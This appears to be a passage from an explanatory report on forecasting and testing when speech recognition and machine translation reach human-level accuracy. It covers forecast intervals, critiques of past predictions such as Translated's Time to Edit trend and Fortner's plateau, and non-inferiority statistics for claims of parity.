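Here μ is the average change per step and n is a random change with standard deviation K. Random changes accumulate, because each step starts from where the last one ended. Ordinary linear regression assumes they are temporary, so that a recogniser that improved unusually fast one year would be expected to return to the trend the next. The random walk is more realistic when a new kind of network lowers the error rate permanently, but sampling error is temporary, as regression assumes.

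The forecast for τ steps ahead is y(now) + μτ, with μ estimated from m past steps. Two kinds of uncertainty add up. The random changes in the next τ steps have a total variance of K²τ. The estimate of μ has a variance of K²/m, and projecting it τ steps ahead multiplies this by τ². Together they give

forecast variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Google's three figures are two years apart, which gives two steps. The logarithm of the error rate changed by ln(8/23) = −1.06 in the first step and by ln(4.9/8) = −0.49 in the second. The average change is −0.77 and the standard deviation is K = 0.40. The forecast for 2019, one step ahead, is 4.9 × e^(−0.77) = 2.3%, with a standard error of 0.40 × √1.5 = 0.49 on the logarithmic scale.

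With plenty of data, a 95% interval would extend 1.96 standard errors each way. With only two steps, K itself is so uncertain that the multiplier is 12.7, from Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom. The interval therefore extends 12.7 × 0.49 = 6.2 each way. Since e^6.2 is about 500, the interval for the 2019 error rate runs from 1/500 of the forecast to 500 times the forecast, or from 0.005% to more than 1,000%. Three points therefore give almost no information about the fourth unless we also use other knowledge.

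One way to estimate K is to look at how erratically other technologies have improved. Farmer and Lafond found that K was larger for technologies whose costs fell faster, and fitted the line K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (average yearly fall in the logarithm of cost). The logarithm of Google's error rate fell by 0.39 a year, which gives K = 0.31 a year. If we trust that value and use the normal multiplier of 1.96, the interval for 2019 shrinks to 0.8–6.6%. The interval for 2026 is 0.005–4.2%, which includes both of the rates that Artificial Analysis measured for Google's product. The exponential forecast of 0.15% for 2026 was therefore compatible with a much higher error rate, but publishing the forecast without the interval would have hidden this.

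Borrowing K in this way assumes that error rates behave like the costs of transistors, chemicals and solar panels. But faulty reference transcripts put a floor under error rates, and costs have no floor of that kind, so the method probably overestimates progress once an error rate nears its floor.

An interval for the error rate also gives an interval for the date when the system reaches human level. Suppose a recogniser has an error rate of 10%, people have one of 5%, and ten yearly steps show a halving time of three years with K = 0.2, about the value the fitted line gives for that speed of improvement. The central forecast reaches 5% after three years, the lower edge of the 95% interval after about one year, and the upper edge after about 15. The late side is much longer because the uncertainty keeps growing over time.

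The upper edge never reaches the target if the average fall per step is smaller than the multiplier times K/√m. For Google, the average fall is 0.77 and that product is 3.6, so the interval includes the possibility of never reaching the target.

### How many measurements are enough

The next table shows how the 95% interval narrows as a series gets longer, assuming K stays at Google's 0.40 per step. A factor of 3 means the interval runs from a third of the forecast error rate to three times the forecast.

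| Past steps | Factor one step ahead | Factor five steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | Over a billion |
| 3 | 7 | 540 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 70 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 15 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 9 |

Most of the gain for a one-step forecast comes from the first eight steps of data, which take nine comparable measurements. For a forecast five steps ahead, it is still worth having 16. A reasonable rule is to forecast no further ahead than the length of the record. At that distance τ equals m, so the two parts of the variance are equal, and beyond it uncertainty about the trend is the larger part.

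Measuring more often over the same period hardly improves the estimate of the trend. The average change per step is the total change divided by the number of steps, so it depends only on the first and last measurements. Monthly figures for four years would give a better estimate of K than yearly ones, but a better estimate of the trend requires a record that covers more years.

The Switchboard record covers more years (19.3% in 2000, 8.0% in 2015, 5.8% in 2016, 5.1% in 2017 and 4.3% in 2021). The gaps between measurements are unequal, but the same method works if the variance of the random changes is K² per year. This gives a halving time of 9.7 years and a K of 0.15. The forecast for 2026 is 3.0%, with a 95% interval from 0.9% to 10%. Even here, the evidence for a lasting downward trend is not significant at the 95% level, because the four steps include one very fast year and the model allows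 for long runs of luck. But larger training collections and better networks caused the improvement, which is a good reason to think the trend was real.

### Testing a method on hidden data

A forecaster can test a method by hiding all data after some past date, fitting the curve to the rest, forecasting the hidden values and recording how far off the forecasts were. Repeating this from many dates shows which curve predicts best and whether the 95% intervals contain about 95% of the outcomes. A good fit to data the forecaster has already seen doesn't show either of these things.

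Without the 2017 figure, Google's series has only two points. A straight line through them predicts an error rate of −7% for 2017 and exponential decay predicts 2.8%, compared with the announced 4.9%. The line reaches 5%, which 9to5Google gives as the threshold for human accuracy, in late 2015, and the exponential reaches it in spring 2016. Both dates are a year or more before Google announced that it had reached this level.

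The Switchboard series allows a test with more alternatives. These are forecasts for 2021 that somebody could have made in 2017:

| Method | Forecast for 2021 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay from 2015 and 2017 | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| The same, with a floor of 1.7% | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| Exponential decay from 2000 and 2017 | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| No change since 2017 | 5.1% | 4.3% |

The 1.7% floor is the share of IBM's measured errors that later corrections to the reference transcripts removed, so nobody knew it in 2017. Allowing for the floor helps, but not nearly enough. Progress had also slowed for other reasons, probably including a loss of interest in the benchmark once companies had announced parity on it. Fitting the trend to the long record worked best, but only slightly better than assuming no change. A method should at least beat that assumption before a forecaster relies on it.

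One such test proves little, but Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead and each based on only five yearly changes. The squared errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as the formula gives for independent yearly changes. Each year's change tended to resemble the one before. A forecaster can allow for this by making the interval about 1.4 times as wide on the logarithmic scale, which turns a factor of 3 into a factor of 4.7. There was also some evidence that, beyond 11 years, technologies improved more slowly than forecast.

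Forecast errors fell steadily as the number of past changes used rose from 4 to 8, 12 and then 16. This suggests that a forecaster should keep the older data too, unless what drives progress has clearly changed, as it did when neural networks arrived in speech recognition around 2011.

### How well time and computing power predict scores

In similar tests on language models, the results depend on whether researchers forecast one task or the average of many. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* compared three sizes of Google's PaLM model and found that a task's gain from the small model to the medium one barely predicted its gain from medium to large (R² = 0.04). But two successive gains are a very short record, and a task that has just improved a lot may have little room left to improve.

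Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) used a longer record, with 36 model sizes from 11 designs. It hid the larger models, fitted logistic curves of score against training computing power to the rest, and predicted the hidden models' scores. For average scores over many tasks, predictions for models with ten times the computing power were off by 6 percentage points on average. For individual tasks in the BIG-Bench collection, the average error was 18 points, according to the abstract. The smaller error for averages is a reason to prefer an average across many kinds of speech to a single set of recordings. The method worked poorly when the known models all had low scores, because the steep part of the curve was still to come.

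Turning a forecast based on computing power into a date requires an estimate of how fast training runs will grow. Epoch AI estimated that models would pass the human level of 80% on BIG-Bench at about 6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations of training, with a 90% chance that they would do so by 5 × 10²⁶. The second figure is about eight times the first, so if training runs grew fourfold a year, they would reach it about a year and a half later. Uncertainty about the growth rate widens the range of dates further.

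Computing power also doesn't capture improvements in algorithms, so *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicts a model's rating in head-to-head comparisons from its release date, and then its benchmark score from that rating. It makes separate forecasts for AI agents with basic tools and for agents whose developers have tuned the tools and prompts. Tuning alone can change the predicted date, so a forecaster has to say which kind of agent they mean.

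Predictions within a single training run can be much more accurate. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), a logistic curve fitted to a model's early scores on the language test WinoGrande predicted its later scores with a typical error of 2 percentage points. An exponential curve based on how well the model predicted ordinary text had a typical error of 8 points. The data and network design stay the same during a run, whereas a forecast over several years has to allow for changes in both.

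Individual benchmarks often become too easy within a few years, which leaves only a short record to extrapolate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining 38 benchmarks and 179 models from Epoch AI's database. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fitted

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

to 1,324 scores. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models connect the tests. The equation contains no dates, yet the capability of the leading models rose roughly in a straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45–0.67).

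If that line continues, the error rate on every benchmark follows a logistic curve. Once a benchmark with a slope of 1 has become fairly easy, its error rate should halve every ln 2/0.55 = 1.3 years. Ho and colleagues extended the trend by three years, to October 2028. By their conversion, leading models would then succeed half the time on tasks that take people 17 weeks (95% interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). They call this forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend.

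A straight line may also be too simple. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared several curves by how well each predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. On three of four measures, progress had sped up compared with a single line from 2023 onwards. Two separate lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. A single line fitted before these models appeared would have predicted too little progress, and the usual interval around it would not have allowed for a lasting change in the trend.

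## How past extrapolations to human level turned out

In December 2022, the company Translated predicted in *The Speed of Progress Towards Singularity in AI* that machine translation would reach human level in about six years, meaning that the best professional translators would need no longer to correct a machine's translation than a colleague's. Translated had measured the trend over seven years of paid work, which makes this the clearest case of extrapolating measurements of a deployed system to human level. The forecast can't be checked until 2027 or 2028, but several forecasts about speech recognition already can be.

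### Seconds per word

The translation company Translated uses a measure called Time to Edit, which is the time a translator spends checking and correcting a machine-translated passage, divided by the number of words in the original. Its *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* draws on 2 billion edits that 136,000 freelancers made in Matecat, the company's editing software. The average fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds in 2022, according to TNW's *AI translation firm unveils 'world-first' timeline to singularity* (2023). Translators take about 1 second per word to check a colleague's translation that needs no changes, so the company treats 1 second as human level.

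Time to Edit fell by 1.5 seconds in seven years, or 0.21 seconds a year. At that pace it reaches 1 second after another 4.7 years, around the start of 2027. MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* gives the date as 2027 or 2028. (It also gives the pace as a little more than a tenth of a second a year, which would take nearly ten years. Its own averages, about 3 seconds in 2017 and just over 2 in 2022, imply almost twice that pace.)

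Marco Trombetti, the company's chief executive, told TNW that the forecast applied to the top ten languages and texts of average complexity, and that it might never come true for some rare languages. In an interview for MultiLingual's *The approaching singularity*, he acknowledged that the last stretch might be harder and take more years.

The straightness of the line surprised the company. It explains that each further gain requires exponentially more resources, but the resources also grow exponentially. It cites computing power that doubles every two years, a volume of translated text that grows by 6.2% a year, and a 44-fold fall between 2012 and 2019 in the computation needed for training. If Time to Edit equals a − b × log(resources), exponential growth in resources does produce a straight line. But if it followed a power law, as translation errors did in Baidu's experiments, the same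 growth would produce exponential decay. In either case the line has to flatten soon, because it reaches zero in 2031 and checking a text always takes some reading time. The forecast date depends on whether the line flattens before or after it reaches 1 second.

The line also covers three different translation engines. Translators first used Google's statistical system, then its neural one, and from 2018 mostly the company's own ModernMT. The company had expected a sudden drop with each new engine, and thinks it saw none because translators chose when to switch. A trend of this kind continues only if new engines keep being released. The company scheduled its next system, Lara, for release in Matecat in December 2024.

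### What the filters do to the trend

Before calculating the average, the company removed every sentence that translators had left unchanged. As an engine improves, more of its sentences need no editing and are removed, which leaves the harder ones. Phrase, a maker of translation software, shows in its analysis *98* how misleading this can be. Suppose three sentences in a five-sentence job need edits, which take 6, 8 and 10 seconds. After the engine improves, only two need edits, which take 8 and 10 seconds. The average for edited sentences rises from 8 to 9 seconds, although the average for all five falls from 4.8 to 3.6.

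Including unchanged sentences could shift the projected date a lot. Suppose translators left 20% of sentences unchanged in 2015 and 50% in 2022 (invented shares), and spent 1 second per word on each. With edited sentences averaging 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 and 2 in 2022, the average for all sentences would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 3.0 seconds in 2015 and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 seconds in 2022. A straight line through those two averages reaches 1 second in 2024.

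This filter also makes the 1-second target unsuitable, because one second is the time for checking a translation that needs no changes, and the filter removes those translations from the machine's average. If an engine got 95% of sentences right, its Time to Edit would come entirely from the other 5% and might always stay well above 1 second. ModernMT's *The March Towards AI Singularity and Why It Matters*, a post on the company's blog, describes a different target, the time for checking colleagues' translations "which may or may not require editing". That time must be more than 1 second, and if it were 1.2 seconds, the straight line would reach it about a year earlier.

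The company also removed sentences that took more than 10 seconds per word, since the translator had probably been interrupted or the sentence was unusually complex. A poor engine produces more sentences that really take that long to edit, so this filter probably lowered the early averages most. If 5% of sentences had really taken 15 seconds per word in 2015 and 1% in 2022, the averages including them would be 4.1 and 2.1 seconds. Including them would move the projected date by less than a year, but the filter could still have hidden a curve in the trend by making a steep early fall that later flattened out look straighter. Phrase found that removing passages that took more than 30 seconds made little difference in its own large datasets. The effect may be small here too, but the company could settle this by publishing the series without the filter.

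### The date under other curves

These forecasts use only the 3.5 seconds of 2015 and the 2 seconds of 2022:

| Curve | Estimate for 2017 | Forecast for 2026 | Reaches human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.1 s | 1.1 s | 2027 |
| Exponential decay | 3.0 s | 1.5 s | 2031 |
| Exponential decay of the gap above 1 second | 2.9 s | 1.6 s | Within 0.1 s in 2040 |

With exponential decay, Time to Edit halves every 7/log₂(3.5/2) = 8.7 years, so it goes from 2 seconds to 1 in 2031. The last row applies exponential decay only to the gap between machine and human. That gap shrank from 2.5 seconds to 1 in seven years, a halving time of 5.3 years. At that rate it takes another 17.6 years to shrink to a tenth of a second, and it never closes completely.

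The 2017 average was around 3 seconds, which fits all three curves, so the published data don't favor the straight line. The last curve seems the most natural, because better translation can't reduce the time it takes to read a sentence. By 2026 the curves are far enough apart that one new average, calculated the same way, would show whether the straight line still fits.

### What the company has published since

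Translated doesn't appear to have published a new average Time to Edit since the 2-second figure for 2022. Its *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft* still describes a linear decline lasting more than a decade and a human level that is "rapidly approaching", and its *Reducing Post-Editing Time While Getting More from Machine Translation* recommends the measure to customers, but neither gives a current number. A fall to about 1.1 seconds would be excellent advertising, so the lack of a new figure is weak evidence that the decline has slowed, though the company may just prefer other measures for marketing. Other translation companies have the records for an independent check. Silvia Terribile, for example, studied translation and revision speeds at one of them, using 90 million words by 879 translators.

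The company has published newer figures for errors per thousand words, which professional reviewers mark by hand. In 2022 it reported about 50 errors for machine translation, 10 after a top translator reviewed the text and 5 after a second review. In November 2024, Translated's *The Power of Languages* reported 2.4 for Lara. If the 2022 machine translation figure and Lara's measured the same thing, errors would have halved every five or six months, and Lara's output would be better than text corrected by two professionals. A change of test probably explains much of the fall. The 2022 figure describes the company's usual results, whereas Translated's *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities* describes counting Lara's errors in chats, reviews and product descriptions.

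Another result in that assessment is hard to reconcile with 2.4 errors per thousand words. Three professionals judged each of Lara's translations of 300 business sentences into nine languages, and in 65% of cases at least two of them found the translation suitable for professional use. At that error rate, only about 5% of 20-word sentences would contain an error, but the reviewers rejected 35% of the translations. Perhaps the business sentences were much harder than the chats, or reviewers reject many translations in which they wouldn't mark a definite error.

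In July 2026, Translated (2026) announced Lara 3. Translated's *The world’s most reliable AI translator* gives the share of translations into 21 languages that at least two of three professionals approved:

| System | Approved |
|---|---|
| Lara 3 | 82% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 80% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 80% |
| DeepL | 73% |
| Google Translate | 66% |

These are a vendor's results for its own product, and the lead over the general-purpose models is small. The web page describes the 82% as translations rated "perfect", but reviewers could choose only between "good" and "bad", according to Translated's *Lara 3 Overview* (2026). In the same document, Translated advises buyers to scrutinise vendors' comparisons, including its own.

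Lara's approval rate rose from 65% to 82% between the two tests, but the sentences and languages also changed. Google Translate and DeepL, which both scored 54–58% in the earlier test, went up by at least 8 and 15 points. Either they improved as well or the new test was easier, so we can't attribute all of Lara's rise to improvements in Lara. We also don't know how far 82% is from human level, because the reviewers saw no human translations in the new test.

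### Tests by others

Nunziatini and Speroni (2026), two researchers at Welocalize, another translation company, tested five systems on real customer texts in ten languages for *AI Post-Editing in Production*. Sixty professional translators marked the errors without knowing which system had produced each translation. Google Translate's rate of major or critical errors ranged from 0.09 per segment in marketing texts to 0.33 in texts about medical devices. Segments in the full collection averaged 7.8 words. If those in the reviewed sample were about as long, Google Translate made roughly 12 to 42 serious errors per thousand words. The best system, in which a language model corrected Google's output using the customer's style rules and approved examples, made roughly 8 to 28.

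These rates are 3 to 12 times Lara's 2.4, even though they leave out minor errors. Nunziatini and Speroni didn't test Lara, and their reviewers may have been stricter. But if Lara made only 2.4 errors of any kind on the same texts, it would be far ahead of everything in the study. That is hard to believe, because Lara 3 beats general-purpose models by only two points in the vendor's own comparison.

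Intento, which sells translation automation, reported in its yearly market survey for 2025 that systems without special instructions made 10–15 errors per text, while systems given the customer's requirements made 0–2. It also reported that reviewers often couldn't tell AI translations from human ones. This supports Trombetti's view that machines have already reached human level for some kinds of work. The survey also shows that machine translation has no single error rate, because the same technology can make several times more errors without instructions on terms and tone.

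The Intento surveys can't replace the missing Time to Edit series, because their method changes too. In 2025 Intento stopped scoring individual sentences and began judging complete texts (Sinitsyna, *It's not about the MT engine anymore*). Intento's *The State of Translation Automation 2025* covered 46 systems and 11 language pairs. The 2026 edition, published in October, covers 229 systems and 100 languages. Adding dozens of smaller languages could raise the average error rate even if every system improved.

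Tom Kocmi, an organiser of WMT, the main annual contest for translation systems, told the industry news site Slator that claims of human parity are unreliable. The 2025 contest deliberately used harder texts, including literature and error-filled speech transcripts, which exposed far more weaknesses than in earlier years. Translated's *Machine Translation in 2026* is more cautious than Translated's earlier forecast, and concludes that machine translation can handle more work but does not remove the need for human judgement.

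### Fortner's plateau

Robert Fortner argued in *Rest in Peas* (2010) that speech recognition had stopped improving. By his account, accuracy had levelled off at 80% in 2001, and more data and computing power no longer helped. People reached up to 98%, so machines made ten times as many errors. He also took it as a bad sign that the US defence agency DARPA had stopped funding the work and that NIST no longer tested recognisers on conversation.

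Fortner was right that progress had slowed. The best word error rate on Switchboard fell only from 19.3% in 2000 to about 14% ten years later. But he was wrong to expect that any further progress would require machines that understood language, perhaps by imitating the brain. Data and computing power began to help again once researchers used them to train neural networks, which brought the rate down to 5.1% by 2017.

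His human target was also too strict. An accuracy of 98% is realistic for clear speech, but Microsoft and IBM later measured human error rates of 5.9% and 5.1% on the Switchboard calls. The machines of 2000 therefore made three to four times as many errors as people.

Critics at the time mostly objected to how he judged the field. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn’t Dead* called the analysis thorough but pointed out that it was mainly about stagnating research. Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* compared it to declaring aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't fly to the moon. Neither objection rebuts the claim that error rates had stopped falling.

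Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?* contains better evidence against Fortner, although Jeff Atwood, the programmer who wrote it, agreed with him. In 2004 a man named Mike Bliss read a poem to his computer, which transcribed "one day it will grow up" as "won't day it will grow bop". He tried again in 2008, after training the software on his voice for five minutes, and it got all but two words right. This is one speaker and one poem, and the training must have helped, but it suggests that dictation software was improving while the record for telephone conversations hardly changed.

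### The 2016 survey of experts

In 2016 the research organisation AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. One was to transcribe noisy recordings of people with different accents as well as an ordinary person can. The median answers gave a 10% chance by 2021, a 50% chance by 2026 and a 90% chance by 2036. A task counted as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to.

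A February 2023 review of the forecasts scored this one as achieved. OpenAI had reported that its speech recogniser Whisper came close to professional transcribers in English, and the reviewer reasoned that a typical person is worse than a professional. One reader had planned to score it as not achieved, because machines were still well behind the best transcribers, but changed his mind when he saw that the question asked about a typical human. Another reader tried Whisper himself. It correctly transcribed "Hyderabad" from a clear recording, where YouTube's captions had "hyper bus and". He thought it did worse than a typical person would on a noisy recording with accented speech.

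This disagreement affects how accurate the experts appear. The review used the Brier score, the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the task was achieved and 0 if not. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. For transcription the review took their forecast as 10%, which adds (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 to the total if machines had succeeded and 0.01 if they hadn't. Over 32 tasks, that one judgement changes the average by 0.025, more than half of the experts' lead over answering 50% every time.

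The review's 10% was rounded down, because it used the last probability whose forecast date had passed. By early 2023, the experts' 10% date had passed but their 50% date had not. A straight line between the two dates would give about 14%. The experts' answers also depended on the wording of the question. They gave later forecasts for transcription when asked how likely success was by a certain year than when asked in which year it would reach a certain probability.

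The experts' 50% date has arrived, but the question, read literally, is still open. Recognisers probably outperform a typical person on clear English. But Alibaba's recogniser still got 20% of words wrong in a noisy canteen after special training, and nobody has reported how many words typical people get wrong on those recordings. A slightly different question would have been settled much sooner, since Microsoft announced parity with professional transcribers on telephone calls in October 2016, within months of the survey.

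### Google's silence and Hannun's predictions

In 2019 a VentureBeat columnist wondered whether Google's speech recogniser had stalled at its 2017 error rate of 4.9%, but had no newer figure to check. By 2026 Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe had an error rate of 2.6%, probably on harder material than the phone requests of 2017, so any stall was temporary.

In 2021 Hannun made a set of predictions for 2030. The table compares most of them with the evidence available by December 2026.

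| Prediction for 2030 | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Developers will rely on pretrained models and on speech that nobody has transcribed by hand | Correct. Many leading recognisers build on pretrained language models and learn largely from machine-made transcripts |
| Most recognition will run on the user's own device | Unclear. The products with the lowest published error rates run on servers |
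| Researchers will stop publishing small improvements in word error rate on benchmarks | Not yet. Several developers announced new records in 2026 |
| Recognisers will pass on a graph of possible wordings instead of one transcript | Partly. Google's voice search no longer needs a transcript, but it matches the sound directly to answers |
| Recognisers will adapt to individual users | Partly. Some accept a user's own word list |
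| Machines will do 99% of transcription | Unclear. There is no agreed way to count it |
| Voice assistants will improve only gradually | Wrong |

Hannun expected voice assistants to improve slowly because computers were poor at understanding language, particularly in long conversations and questions on any subject. ChatGPT appeared about 15 months later and could handle both, although with mistakes. Hannun was right about the obstacle, but a new kind of model overcame much of it sooner than he expected.

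He based the prediction about benchmarks on Switchboard and a collection of audiobook readings, where recognisers had already beaten the published human error rates. Interest in these did fade, but developers moved on to new tests and kept competing on word error rate. They now also compete on language coverage and range of uses. *Meta Latest Lab With Real-Time Multilingual Transcription* (Stasimioti, 2026) reports that Meta trained its latest recogniser on more than 70 languages and aims it at live captions, voice agents and recordings with several speakers.

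The 99% prediction is hard to score because Hannun also expected people to check the results and correct difficult passages. Forecasters might disagree about whether a machine transcript corrected by a person counts as automated. Prices, at least, favour his prediction, since in 2022 Microsoft's recogniser cost about a fortieth as much as a human service with a similar error rate.

Hannun also thought accuracy would change less dramatically in the 2020s than in the 2010s. He is right so far in percentage points. The best error rate on Switchboard fell by about 10 points in the decade to 2021, while the rate on the Artificial Analysis index fell from 4.1% for a 2022 version of Whisper to 1.7% for the leader in November 2026. He may turn out to be wrong in proportional terms, since the halving time was about six years on Switchboard and about three on the index. The comparison is rough because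 the two series use different recordings. Forecasters who predict slower progress need to say whether they mean fewer percentage points or a smaller share of the remaining errors.

### Why the forecasts went wrong

Most of these misses and doubts have one of four causes:

| Cause | Forecasts affected |
|---|---|
| New method | Fortner's plateau, Hannun on voice assistants |
| Wrong target | Fortner's 98% for people, Translated's 1 second |
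| Changed or discontinued measure | Time to Edit after 2022, Google after 2017 |
| Unclear question | The 2016 survey on transcription, Hannun's 99% |

Even a wide forecast interval made during Fortner's plateau would not have allowed for new methods. Extending the slow fall in the Switchboard error rate, from 19.3% in 2000 to 14% in 2010, would have given a forecast of 11% for 2017 and 5.1% only around 2040. Farmer and Lafond's method, with the variability they found for technologies that improve this slowly, gives a 95% interval of 8.3–15% for 2017. Widening it by a factor of 1.4, based on their own tests, lowers the bottom only to 7.3%. Both intervals miss the actual rate of 5.1% by a wide margin because the calculation assumes that a technology that improves slowly also improves steadily. Early results with neural networks would have been a better warning than anything in the error rates.

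Intervals around a curve don't cover the other causes of forecast error. If the human figure for Time to Edit should be 1.2 seconds instead of 1, the exponential forecast moves from 2031 to 2028, however precisely the company measured the trend. An unclear question can't be fixed once the outcome is known, because by then people know which reading favours their side. The survey could have avoided most of the argument by naming a set of noisy recordings and having a specified group of people transcribe them in 2016.

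The hardest problem to guard against is a measure being discontinued, since the forecaster usually doesn't control the measure. The company Translated can still show whether its own forecast was right by publishing the 2027 average, calculated with the filters it used in 2022, along with the time its translators take to check each other's work. An outsider who wants to bet on the date should first agree with the other side on how to settle the bet if the company publishes nothing.

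## How to test whether a system has matched people

Settling a forecast of human level requires comparing the system with people and deciding whether any remaining gap matters. Medical researchers use non-inferiority tests for the same problem, to show that a new drug works about as well as an established one. These tests also suit error rates.

The tester first fixes a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall against people that they will still accept. People and the machine then transcribe the same recordings. The tester scores both against the same reference transcripts and computes a 95% interval for the difference

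d = machine's error rate − people's error rate

If δ is the margin, the interval can support three different claims:

| Claim | Where the whole interval for d must lie |
|---|---|
| The machine is better than people (superiority) | Below 0 |
| The machine is not worse by more than the margin (non-inferiority) | Below δ |
| The machine and people are about equally good (equivalence) | Between −δ and δ |

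A claim of human parity is a non-inferiority claim, meaning that the machine's error rate exceeds people's by less than a margin set in advance. With a 95% interval, a machine that is truly worse by the full margin passes only 2.5% of the time. A machine can still pass when it is measurably worse than people. If the margin is 0.5 percentage points and the interval for the difference in error rates runs from 0.1 to 0.4, people make fewer errors, but the machine passes because the tester decided beforehand that a gap of that size doesn't matter.

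*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses the same three categories to compare decision models, though it accepts a 90% interval for equivalence. It adds a fourth outcome, "no difference detected", for an interval that includes zero but supports none of the three claims.

### Choosing the margin

Testers have to set the margin before they see the results, because anyone who has seen them can pick a margin that the machine just meets. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) strongly discourages changing the margin afterwards, and warns against choosing a wide one just because a trial is too small to meet a narrow one. The agency's 2005 guideline states that no rule for the size of the margin can cover every situation.

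For speech, one reasonable guide is how much the error rates of good transcribers differ. After their transcripts were checked, IBM's three transcribers had error rates between 5.1% and 5.6% on Switchboard. A customer who would be happy with any of the three should accept a machine that is half a percentage point worse than the best of them.

A system's low price doesn't justify a wider margin. The draft guideline rejects the equivalent argument for drugs, that a less effective treatment can still count as non-inferior if it is expected to have other advantages. A speech recogniser that costs a fortieth as much as a human transcriber may well be the better buy even if its error rate is two points higher, but it hasn't matched the transcriber's accuracy.

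A margin in percentage points also becomes looser as error rates fall. Half a point is a tenth of a 5% error rate but half of a 1% error rate. If people got 1% of words wrong and the machine 1.4%, the machine would make 40% more errors and could still pass under a half-point margin, given enough data. A tester who expects such low rates might use a relative margin, for example at most 10% more errors than people.

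Every new system must be compared with people rather than with the system it replaces. Suppose a company replaces its transcribers with a recogniser whose error rate is 0.4 points higher than theirs, then tests each new recogniser against the previous one with a margin of 0.5 points. After four more replacements, each 0.4 points worse than the last, the error rate would be 2 points above the human rate, even though every system had passed its test.

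### The Switchboard claim of 2016

Microsoft announced parity on Switchboard with error rates of 5.8% for its recogniser and 5.9% for professional transcribers. The test has a little over 21,000 words, so the gap of 0.1 percentage points is about 21 words. If errors were independent, each rate alone would have a standard error of √(0.058 × 0.942 / 21,000) = 0.16 percentage points, which is larger than the gap.

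But errors cluster by speaker, and the test has only 40 speakers. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends calculating one figure for each independent unit, here each speaker. The standard error of the difference is then

SE = √((σ_M² + σ_H² − 2ρσ_Mσ_H) / K)

where K is the number of speakers, σ_M and σ_H are the standard deviations of the machine's and people's error rates across speakers, and ρ is the correlation between the two. Stolcke and Droppo give standard deviations of 2.8 points for the machine and 3.4 for people, and a correlation of 0.65. The standard error is therefore

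√((2.8² + 3.4² − 2 × 0.65 × 2.8 × 3.4) / 40) = 0.42 points

Using the same recordings for both makes the test much more precise. Without the correlation term, the standard error would be 0.70 points, and the test would need almost three times as many speakers to reach the same precision.

The 95% interval for the difference is about −0.9 to +0.7 points. The recogniser would have passed with a margin of one point and failed with a margin of half a point. Xiong and colleagues announced parity without stating a margin, so we can't say whether it passed.

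Stolcke and Droppo later reported no significant difference between the machine's errors and the transcribers' in any of three standard statistical tests. That is a much weaker result than parity, as we can see by also comparing the machine with the lower human error rate that IBM measured on the same calls. We calculated the intervals below by assuming a standard error of 0.42 points in every comparison.

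| Comparison on Switchboard | Difference in points | 95% interval | Significant difference? | Passes with a one-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's machine (5.8%) and Microsoft's transcribers (5.9%) | −0.1 | −0.9 to 0.7 | No | Yes |
| IBM's machine (5.5%) and IBM's best transcriber (5.1%) | +0.4 | −0.4 to 1.2 | No | No |
| Microsoft's machine (5.8%) and IBM's best transcriber (5.1%) | +0.7 | −0.1 to 1.5 | No | No |

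If "no significant difference" meant parity, Microsoft's machine would have matched both human baselines, and IBM could have announced parity too.

On CallHome, the calls between friends and relatives, the same calculation gives a standard error of about 0.7 points, leaving out two speakers with very little speech. Microsoft's difference of −0.3 points then has an interval from about −1.6 to +1.0, so it is unclear whether its system would have passed even with a one-point margin. IBM's machine was 3.5 points worse than IBM's best transcriber, a gap of about five standard errors and larger than any reasonable margin. Saon and colleagues called parity on CallHome "a distant dream".

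These intervals account for the choice of speakers but not the choice of transcribers. With one transcriber, the result strictly applies only to that person. IBM's three checked transcripts suggest that variation among transcribers adds little uncertainty on Switchboard. Their error rates have a standard deviation of 0.26 points, so the average of three has a standard error of 0.15, which would raise the total standard error from 0.42 to about 0.45. Transcribers selected less carefully would probably differ more.

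### How many speakers a parity test needs

Suppose the machine and people really have the same error rate. For an 80% chance of passing, the standard error can be at most δ/2.8. (The 2.8 is 1.96 for the 95% interval plus 0.84 for the 80% chance.) With the variation measured on Switchboard, this gives:

| Margin | Speakers needed |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 55 |
| 0.5 points | 220 |
| 0.3 points | 610 |
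| 0.1 points | 5,500 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of speakers needed. The number also depends on how the machine's true error rate compares with people's. With a margin of 0.5 points, the test needs about 110 speakers if the machine is 0.2 points better than people, and about 610 if it is 0.2 points worse. The 40 speakers on Switchboard were too few for any margin much below one point.

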